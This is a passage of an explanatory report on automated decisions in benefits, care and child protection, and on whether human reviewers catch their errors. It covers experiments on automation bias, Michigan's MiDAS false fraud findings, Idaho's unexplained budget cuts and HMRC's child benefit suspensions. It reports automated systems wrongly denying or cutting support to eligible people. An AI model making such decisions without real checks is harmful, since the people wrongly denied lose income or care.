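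By early July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill from the opposition senator Anne Ruston to require human oversight, although the governing Labor Party opposed it, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). By then Rae had promised that the government would devise its own mechanism, the same article reported. The bill would also need to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In August the Senate backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool and restore the override, Aged Care Insite reported, but the motion doesn't bind the government.

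In late November a Senate committee was still calling for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. The government expects to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of how the algorithm sets funding and priority, and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027.

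Australia may extend this approach to disability support. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards software that generates a person's budget from an assessment of their needs, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* compares the scheme's scoring tools with the aged-care one and notes that the government has not published how they weight the answers. Neither article makes clear whether staff will be able to change a budget that the software generates, so it is uncertain whether the aged-care restriction applies there too.

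### What a reviewer needs

For a reviewer to correct a wrongful denial, four things have to happen. The reviewer must have time to examine the case, see the fact that shows the denial is wrong, have the authority to change the result, and be willing to use it. The share of errors that sign-off catches is therefore roughly a product of four probabilities. If each is 80%, sign-off catches about 41% of errors. If any one of them is zero, sign-off catches nothing, however good the other three are. (Automation bias can lower the total further.)

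| What the reviewer needs | Cigna's medical directors | Arkansas nurses from 2016 | Australian assessors from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Missing, if the 1.2-second average is right | Present | Present |
| The full file | Missing: mainly codes and the coverage policy | Mostly present, from a home visit | Mostly present, from a visit or call |
| Authority to change the result | Present on paper | Missing | Missing |
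| No penalty for disagreeing | Disputed | Irrelevant without authority | Irrelevant without authority |

An employer can discourage disagreement without punishing anyone. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases. A doctor working at the average speed would clear 500 claims in the ten minutes a colleague might spend reading one file. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and ProPublica did not report that the company had disciplined any of them for approving one.

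## Experiments on people checking a machine's recommendation

Cigna's doctors had little time and Arkansas's nurses had no authority, so neither case shows how many wrongful denials a reviewer with enough time and authority would catch. Researchers can measure this by showing people a mix of right and wrong recommendations and counting how often they overrule the wrong ones.

### What an independent reviewer adds

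Suppose software fails to recognise 30% of valid claims, and a reviewer working alone would also fail to recognise 30%. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to miss a valid claim because the software did, both will miss only 9% (30% of 30%), so 90 out of 1,000 valid claims will be wrongly denied. If the reviewer always defers to the software, 300 will be wrongly denied.

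Most reviewers will fall between the independent reviewer and the one who always defers. The number to look for is the chance that a reviewer misses an error the software has already made, which here is 30% for the first and 100% for the second. A reviewer halfway between them misses 65% of these errors and leaves 195 wrongful denials.

Reviewers can also lose independence by relying on the same evidence as the software, even if they don't defer to it. If Ana's reviewer had relied on the same two-year-old walking test the software used, the reviewer would probably have reached the same wrong answer without seeing the software's recommendation.

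### Caseworkers with a wrong answer on the screen

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the work of a benefits office. It recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles who help people apply for food aid (SNAP) but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and made some of them wrong, so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

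On average, unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right, and those with a chatbot got about 70%. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points.

But when a suggestion was wrong, caseworkers did worse than if they had seen nothing. Across the 35 questions that allowed this comparison, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 18 points, from 38%. The damage was greatest on easy questions. About three quarters of unaided answers to these were correct, and a wrong suggestion reduced that share by roughly two thirds. So caseworkers who would have missed about 25% of these answers on their own missed about 75% when the chatbot was wrong. If a chatbot made mistakes on 30% of such questions, independent caseworkers would repeat its mistake or make their own on 7.5% of all questions, while these caseworkers would do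 so on 22.5%. (Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They said they followed the suggestions about 70% of the time, and their agreement didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

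Community health workers in India, known as ASHAs, were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its wrong ones. They followed 90% of the wrong advice from a version presented as a friend, but only 9.1% from a version presented as the health department. They still trusted 90.5% of the second version's correct answers. A difference this large needs to be replicated, especially since 9.1% could be as little as one answer in eleven.

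### Advice that matches what people already think

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers could correct some of the software's errors, but would be a poor check on errors they were inclined to make themselves.

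In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants to evaluate teachers and gave them a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants who believed an algorithm had made the prediction didn't defer to it more than those who believed a human expert had, so the researchers found no automation bias. In their next experiment, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. When they repeated the experiment with civil servants, soon after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, they found neither automation bias nor this difference by ethnicity.

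These experiments tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to an expert, so the results don't prove that automation bias is a myth, although they are sometimes cited as proof. People who defer heavily and equally to both would show no difference in these experiments, but they would still approve most wrongful denials.

Frequent disagreement with a machine doesn't prove good review either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had done an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned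 more if they chose someone who had done well. Some chose alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which the researchers described as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the AI still affected their choices. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The experiment shows that reviewers can often overrule software and still absorb its bias, so an insurer whose doctors overruled its software in 45% of cases could still make biased decisions.

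HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Their choices mirrored the racial bias that the researchers had built into simulated AI suggestions.

### Child-protection workers who resisted wrong scores

Some of the best evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see, for most reports, a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculated from government records. The fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the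 workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

The workers often resisted scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They appear to have been right to do so, since staff later offered services to more than half of the underrated families they investigated in this range, but to only 15% of the others.

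Workers showed some resistance to scores that were too high, but less than they showed to low scores. The highest scores carried a flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a flagged report. They investigated 57% of the reports flagged because of the fault, compared with 66% of all flagged reports.

This wasn't a controlled experiment, and most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The workers also had the advantages of knowing what the caller had said, being able to open the original records, and having learned the job before the tool existed. The fault often replaced a family's history with zeros, so a worker who opened the records could see what was missing. The workers' mistakes were therefore less likely to match the software's than those of Cigna's doctors, who worked mainly from the same codes as PxDx.

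A randomised trial in Colorado also found that child-protection staff used a risk score but did not simply follow it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children from families reported to a large county's child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers could see the score for a randomly chosen group of families, and they consulted it in at least 73% of those cases.

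Children whose families had a score available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams with the score didn't investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from searching through family history and let them concentrate on the new allegation, which the model didn't use. Their simulations suggest that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, though the trial didn't test decisions made by software alone. The improvement in the main index of harm to children only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), so other counties should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the exact size of the benefit.

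The Colorado trial shows that software can improve decisions when staff have information that the software lacks. The trial included no deliberate errors, so it doesn't show how many wrong scores the teams caught.

### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

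Within that average, combining people and AI produced a gain when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

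More recent AI hasn't removed this problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the newer one linked them to larger gains over people working alone. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. An insurer therefore can't assume that a sentence explaining each recommendation will make its reviewers effective.

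A reviewer who lowers accuracy may still be worth keeping, because these averages count all errors alike. Suppose software recommends 100 denials and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer overturns 10 of the wrong ones but also 15 of the 80 sound ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, which would count as a loss in a meta-analysis, but the reviewer has halved the wrongful denials. Whether that is worth 15 wrongful approvals depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

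### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring is the influence of a number or answer that a person has already seen. A reviewer who reads "deny" and then opens the file may look for reasons to deny, or may adjust too little after finding a reason to approve, so some agencies might want reviewers to decide before they see the software's answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the results of a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen to anchoring. Participants predicted how defendants would behave if released before trial, and some saw a risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the score brought no gain in accuracy, whereas *Man and machine* (2026) reports that people with the score were more accurate than people without it, though less accurate than the algorithm. The Los Angeles experiment is clearer evidence that a displayed answer can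 cause mistakes, since caseworkers with and without the chatbot answered the same questions. But it can't separate anchoring from a reasonable belief among caseworkers that the chatbot was more likely than they were to get the rules right.

Time pressure makes it harder to find the evidence against a recommendation. Earlier experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that time pressure and complex tasks may both increase over-reliance on software. But people can also over-rely on software without time pressure. Wrong suggestions from a chatbot misled the Los Angeles caseworkers, who took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it. Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per PxDx denial would be too short for a reviewer to read one of those questions.

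People also miss errors more often when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in images that resembled baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After a long run of images without a tool, people stop searching sooner.

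A reviewer who has seen 99 sound denials may well give up sooner on the hundredth. But reading a file differs from scanning a picture, and wrongful denials aren't always that rare, as SNAP's 17% shows. Even where errors are common, reviewers may search as if they were rare, because they seldom hear about the mistakes they let through. The Los Angeles caseworkers didn't agree significantly more often with chatbots that made fewer mistakes, which is weak evidence against the effect there, though 45 questions may be too few for people to become complacent.

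Fear of blame can affect a reviewer who has spotted the machine's error. Having to answer for a decision can reduce automation bias, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, but the effect depends heavily on which mistakes people have to answer for. A child-protection worker risks the most blame for leaving a child in danger. That could explain why the Allegheny workers corrected low scores more reliably than high ones, but so could the missing family histories. A benefits reviewer who overrules a denial may have to defend the payment to an auditor, while a wrongful denial that nobody appeals will probably never be discovered. Fear of blame would then push the reviewer towards denying claims.

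The evidence for this in benefits work is indirect. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals. They saw themselves as representing their employer, put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. An insurer could get people like these to follow its software without threatening them, just by letting them think that this was company policy.

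### Does human oversight legitimise faulty systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) uses this evidence to argue against the common policy of requiring people to oversee government algorithms. Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do this job, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's quality and often make its results worse when they overrule it. The policies can then do harm, since the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker who approved the decision can take the blame instead of the officials who bought the software or the company that built it.

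Green therefore argues that an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and that its proposed form of oversight works, before it adopts one. The public should also have a chance to review and reject the plan before adoption.

There is some evidence for the claim about legitimacy. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which human monitoring increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate. Cigna pointed to its doctors' sign-off when patients sued over PxDx. But a promise of human review can also work against an insurer, as Cigna's promise gave those patients more grounds to sue.

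People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. The Allegheny workers corrected many wrong scores, and the Colorado teams did better with software than without it. *Man and machine* also describes research in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations on pretrial decisions, seemingly by using details missing from its data, such as whether a defendant was homeless. In each case, people had useful information that the software lacked and the authority to act on it. Green's burden of proof still applies, because these cases show that oversight can work but leave each agency to find out whether its own does. The same kind of health worker followed 9% of wrong advice from one chatbot and 90% from another, so a general rule that "a human must review the decision" gives little assurance that errors will be caught.

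### How closely the experiments resemble benefit decisions

None of these experiments tested insurers' medical directors or the agency staff who decide benefit claims. The Los Angeles caseworkers are the closest match in subject matter, and the child-protection workers are the closest in handling real cases with real consequences. But a child-protection worker decides whether to intervene in a family, often based on a prediction, while a benefits reviewer usually decides whether someone currently meets a rule.

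The Los Angeles test probably made the task harder than normal in some ways. The researchers chose difficult questions based on errors that auditors had found in real cases, and asked caseworkers not to look anything up. Nobody would lose food aid over a wrong answer, which may have made people less careful, and nearly 37% of them failed a check on whether they were paying attention. (The researchers kept these people in the main results, because they thought caseworkers would often be distracted at work too.)

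In other ways the task was easier than reviewing real cases. Each question had one correct answer, which two experts had confirmed, and the facts needed to find it were on the screen. Real files can be out of date or incomplete, as Ana's was, and the rule may be vague. The caseworkers had no backlog, no scorecard and no employer who saved money when they agreed with the software. Many also saw far more wrong suggestions than a reviewer of good software would, which gave them more reason to be suspicious.

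These differences have opposing effects, so the drop at an insurer could be larger or smaller than 18 points. Wrong answers on the screen misled trained staff who would otherwise have been right, even with no quota to meet, so that finding is much more likely to apply to insurers. Field records can help estimate the size of the effect. In Michigan, for example, auditors could compare automated fraud decisions with ones made partly by people. But reviewers will look worse than they are in such a comparison if the agency sends them its hardest cases, and better if it sends them the easiest.

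## Notice, deadlines and payment during an appeal

When a reviewer misses an error, only the person it harms is likely to notice. That person has to hear about the decision, understand the reason for it and reply before a deadline, often while going without the money. Michigan's unemployment agency made this very hard between 2013 and 2015. It later rechecked tens of thousands of decisions, including ones that nobody had appealed, which agencies rarely do.

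### How MiDAS inferred fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $52 million according to the news outlet Bridge Michigan, processed unemployment claims and looked for fraud. Government Technology reported that MiDAS decided many fraud cases without any human check from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, and that some of the claims dated back to 2007.

The software followed logic trees, which are chains of simple questions with a fixed result at the end of each branch. One source of trouble was how the agency compared its records. Workers claimed benefits by the week, but employers reported wages by the quarter, so the agency averaged the wages over the whole quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, loses her job and then claims benefits. Averaging turns this into $500 a week for all 13 weeks, and she now appears to have hidden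 a job in every week she claimed. (Robodebt's averaging went wrong in the same way.)

Smaller mismatches could also lead to an accusation. Northern Express describes a part-time worker named Martin, whose employer paid every two weeks. Martin halved each payment to get a weekly figure, but the employer reported different weekly amounts, and MiDAS classified the discrepancy as fraud. Clearing this up took a year and a half, and Martin learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

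MiDAS used a questionnaire to get people's side of the story. Failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The system then automatically added large fines and penalties. Claimants who sued said the agency had posted the questions to online accounts they no longer checked, since someone who had found work years earlier had little reason to log in.

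Silence can be good evidence of fraud, but only if an honest person would probably have seen the question. Suppose an agency questions 1,000 people, half of whom committed fraud. Of those who see the message, 95% of the honest people and 20% of the fraudsters reply. If everyone sees it, 425 people stay silent, and only 25 of them (6%) are honest. If only 30% see it, about 828 people stay silent, and 358 of them (43%) are honest. A rule that treats silence as fraud would be right about 94% of the silent people in the first case but only 57% in the second, because fewer people saw the message.

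Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit which found that in 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency did not give adequate notice to people MiDAS had accused, so they could not appeal in time. If the deadline runs from the date the agency issues a decision, it can expire before the person knows about the decision.

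### What Michigan's review found

The state published its results in August 2017. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), staff reviewed 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and nobody had appealed. MiDAS had decided 40,195 of these alone, and staff reversed 85% of those fraud findings. It had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator, and staff reversed 44% of those. That makes about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. (The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.)

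Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. An agency that waited for people to appeal would have missed nearly all of these mistakes.

The 85% is the rate of wrongful fraud findings, not wrongful denials. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to defraud anyone. These people did not owe a fraud penalty, though they might still have owed the state the original overpayment.

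The 41-point gap between the two groups is consistent with a large benefit from human review, though it can't measure one. If investigators accounted for the whole gap, sending them the fully automated cases would have prevented about 16,500 false findings of fraud. But the agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it leaves out everyone an investigator cleared.

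The 44% is more informative because it shows that many bad findings remained in place even when an investigator was involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a quarter's wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed for this purpose. An investigator who trusted the averaged wages would have repeated the software's mistake, just as a reviewer who trusted Ana's old walking test would have.

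Some of those people may have committed fraud. Staff reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. A reversal could simply mean that the agency lacked proof, but the agency had also lacked that proof when it imposed the penalties.

Another 15% of the reversals came after staff managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the deciding information arrived after the agency's original decision. Better contact or a later deadline might therefore have prevented more than a fifth of these mistakes without changing the software's logic.

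The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a federal settlement that made the change binding. After a review, the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million.

Compensation took much longer. The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million to settle *Bauserman*, a class action by people whose property it had seized. A court gave final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, which works out to an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Many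 people MiDAS wrongly accused got nothing from the settlement, because eligibility depended partly on when the state first took their money, as Michigan Public (2022) reported.

### Idaho's unexplained budget cuts

A timely notice can still be useless if it doesn't explain the decision. Idaho's Medicaid program gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for support at home. In July 2011 the state changed the formula that set these budgets, and many people's budgets fell. Their notices gave the new amount but not the reason for the reduction, according to a summary of the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the plaintiffs said the state had cut some benefits by as much as 40% and refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

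Someone who gets such a notice doesn't know what to prove. If an assessor recorded that a man can now eat without help when he can't, his family could answer with a letter from his doctor. If the state reduced the weight that its formula gives to eating, the doctor's letter would change nothing, and he would have to challenge the formula. Suppose eight facts could each explain the cut and his family has time to gather evidence on two of them. If they have to guess, they will pick the right one a quarter of the time. A sentence naming the cause would let them prepare for the real dispute every time. (Blank decision letters in Medicare's WISeR pilot leave people with the same problem.)

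Idaho later asked the court to approve a longer notice that cited the regulations and named the questionnaire the state had used, the Inventory of Individual Needs. Judge B. Lynn Winmill refused because the notice still didn't explain why a person's budget had fallen, as the U.S. District Court for Idaho recounts in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016).

The state could easily have found out how much of each person's cut came from the new formula by running their old answers through it and comparing the result with their old budget. Any difference would come from the formula, and the rest of the cut would come from the new answers. In this respect, software could produce better notices than a caseworker, who may struggle to reconstruct why a judgment changed from one year to the next.

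The Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped Idaho from cutting assistance budgets without adequate notice. The state had argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget did not trigger the right to a fair hearing or deprive anyone of property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The order restored about $30 million of assistance a year, according to *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*, a statement by the ACLU, whose Idaho branch represented the plaintiffs. The case ended in a settlement that covered about 4,000 people and required a new way of setting budgets.

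### Goldberg, Mathews and the price of a safeguard

In the US, arguments about what protections people are owed before a benefit stops usually begin with two Supreme Court cases. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required a hearing before welfare payments stop, because an eligible person may have nothing to live on while waiting for a decision. The government also had to give recipients notice with reasons and let them speak in person and question witnesses against them. An impartial official had to decide the case on the evidence and explain the result.

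The Court took a narrower view in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits after officials considered a questionnaire and medical reports. The Court allowed the government to stop his payments before a hearing, and it set out three factors to weigh:

- the private interest at stake, such as income or care
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
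- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

The Court considered Eldridge's need less urgent than a welfare recipient's because disability insurance does not depend on financial need. He would also get full back pay if he won. The Court expected medical reports to be more reliable than the witness accounts that often decided welfare cases. Courts still use the three factors, and the Sixth Circuit cited them in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier ruling about MiDAS.

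The factors can be written as a test. A safeguard is worthwhile if

Δp × H > C

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of a wrongful denial, H is the harm that such a denial does, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case, including any money paid to people who turn out not to qualify. Suppose a phone call costs $20 and cuts the chance of a wrongful denial from 10% to 6%. It is worth making if a wrongful denial does more than $500 of harm.

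Judges don't do this calculation, and it needs to be used with care. Losing $500 is far worse for someone with no savings, so H can't just be the size of the payment. Agencies also seldom know their error rates, so Δp is a guess. But the test shows why a safeguard that would be too expensive for one clerk's decision can be well worth the money for software. A single check of Michigan's wage averaging would have protected every worker whose wages it distorted, at almost no cost per case.

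### Britain's child benefit suspensions

A more recent UK case provides figures for this test. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but some don't tell HMRC and keep receiving it for years. HMRC therefore began matching its records with travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find parents who seemed to have left and not come back.

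The data had known gaps. Most of it came from details airlines collect before departure, so it could include people who never boarded. One family was flagged after their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The data also covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry appeared to still be abroad.

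In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff dealt with some of this by checking employees' tax records first. If a parent still had a job in the UK, HMRC did not open an enquiry. It opened enquiries into 3,656 other claims and found 61% of them ineligible. That was a good result for a fraud check, and it made a reasonable case for expanding the scheme.

HMRC changed the procedure when it expanded the scheme in August 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The experienced staff weren't available in time and the check was too complicated for their temporary replacements, so HMRC moved it to the end of the process. For travel to most European countries, parents now got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The search also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun.

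By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It stopped the money as soon as it opened each enquiry, and told parents so in the same letter that asked them for evidence. If they didn't reply within a month, HMRC would end their benefit. HMRC says its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. These still count as automated denials here because a data match had picked out the families.

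HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament that by July 27, 2026 HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 of these claimants were eligible and found that about 9,300 (39%) were ineligible. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, 744 of 826 were eligible.

Earlier figures were misleading in both directions. Of the cases closed by November 2025, 8% were ineligible, but by February the share had reached 41%. Eligible parents had good reason to reply quickly, while HMRC closed many of the unanswered cases later. In January 2026, Marks said that people in the 5,600 cases still open had not responded and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Failing to reply was better evidence here than in Michigan, since a parent whose payments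 have just stopped is likely to get in touch, and one who has emigrated may never see the letter. It was still not proof, and the number of ineligible cases fell from 9,600 to 9,300 between March and July as people asked HMRC to reconsider.

Some of the 14,400 may not have qualified. After complaints in October, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof.

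Restoring the employment check would not have been enough to fix the scheme. When HMRC ran a simplified version in the autumn, it cleared 5,327 people, only about 38% of those the National Audit Office counted as eligible. The check can't help parents who are self-employed or not working. HMRC could have helped many more by asking questions before stopping payments.

Paying child benefit to the 9,300 ineligible claimants for four more weeks would have cost about £1 million if each had one child, at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. By comparison, HMRC estimates that this round of enquiries saved £60 million. The £1 million comes to about £70 for each of the 14,400 eligible families, or £140 for each suspension avoided if only half of them had replied within the four weeks. A sudden loss of income could easily do more harm than that to a family living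 from one payment to the next, though probably not to every family.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that suspending payments first matched its approach in similar small-scale checks, and the pilot's high share of ineligible claims gave that approach some support. HMRC also thought that checking a small group was better than making millions of parents regularly prove that they still qualified. That is a good argument for using travel data, but not for stopping payments before parents have had a chance to respond.

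HMRC changed the order when it restarted the scheme in March 2026, so parents now have at least a month to reply before it suspends payments and another month before it makes a final decision. It also restored the employment check at the start and added ferry and rail data. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of them ineligible. This suggests that HMRC can treat eligible families less harshly and still find many incorrect claims, although it now expects to save less than the £350 million it first forecast.

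Backdated payments don't cover everything a family lost while waiting. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, shared among 51 people. It also couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average to get their payments back.

### Keeping the money while the appeal runs

The most direct way to protect someone from a wrongful cut is to keep paying until the appeal is over. US Medicaid rules generally let people keep their existing services if they ask for a hearing before the cut takes effect. The state may have to give only ten days' notice, so the deadline for keeping services can come much sooner than the deadline for appealing. The state may try to recover the cost of those services from people who lose the appeal.

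This protects people who already have a benefit. It would not help Ana, who is asking for a wheelchair she has never had, or a worker whose first unemployment claim the state refuses.

The risk of having to repay can also deter people from keeping their benefits during an appeal. Suppose Ben gets $600 a month and his hearing is five months away. He will owe $3,000 if he keeps the payments and loses, and will get $3,000 in back payments if he gives them up and wins. Keeping them is the better choice on paper, since at worst he has had an interest-free loan, but he may be unable to repay the money if he spends it on rent, and he may also fear a penalty. The risk is especially hard to judge if his notice doesn't explain why the agency thinks he no longer qualifies.

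Some agencies have demanded repayment before the appeal was over. During the pandemic, Michigan tried to recover unemployment benefits from people whose appeals were still open, because its software could not separate those cases from finished ones, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group. The state sometimes wrongly took money from wages or tax refunds. A court halted collection in 2022, and the state settled the case, *Saunders*, for $55 million in May 2025. The case affected more than 23,000 workers, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025).

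The settlement bars Michigan's unemployment agency from collecting overpayments until a person has exhausted every review or appeal, as MIRS's *Preliminary OK Given To $55M Settlement In UIA Collection Case* reported. This restriction will matter to many more people than the settlement paid. In September 2025 the agency prepared to send notices to about 350,000 workers, asking for $2.7 billion in total, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan unemployment agency to resume collecting jobless overpayments* (2025). That averages about $7,700 each.

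Payment pending appeal also doesn't help when an agency holds a claim without deciding it. In December 2022, Michigan had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit quoted by Michigan Capitol Confidential. An honest worker whose claim was under investigation could go unpaid for months without receiving a denial to appeal. Many of the claims may have been false, since fraud was a serious problem during the pandemic.

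### The lasting cost of waiting

In *Mathews*, the Court gave weight to Eldridge's right to full back pay if he won, which assumes that late payment can repair most of the harm. Some of the best evidence against this assumption comes from a study of the same disability program, *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2017).

The researchers compared applicants whose claims went to faster and slower examiners, since offices assigned similar applications to examiners more or less at random. Comparing applicants only by how long they waited would be misleading, because complicated cases take longer and may involve sicker people. Slow examiners (90th percentile) took 1.9 months longer than fast ones (10th percentile). They were no more or less likely to approve a claim, so differences in their applicants' later lives probably came from the wait.

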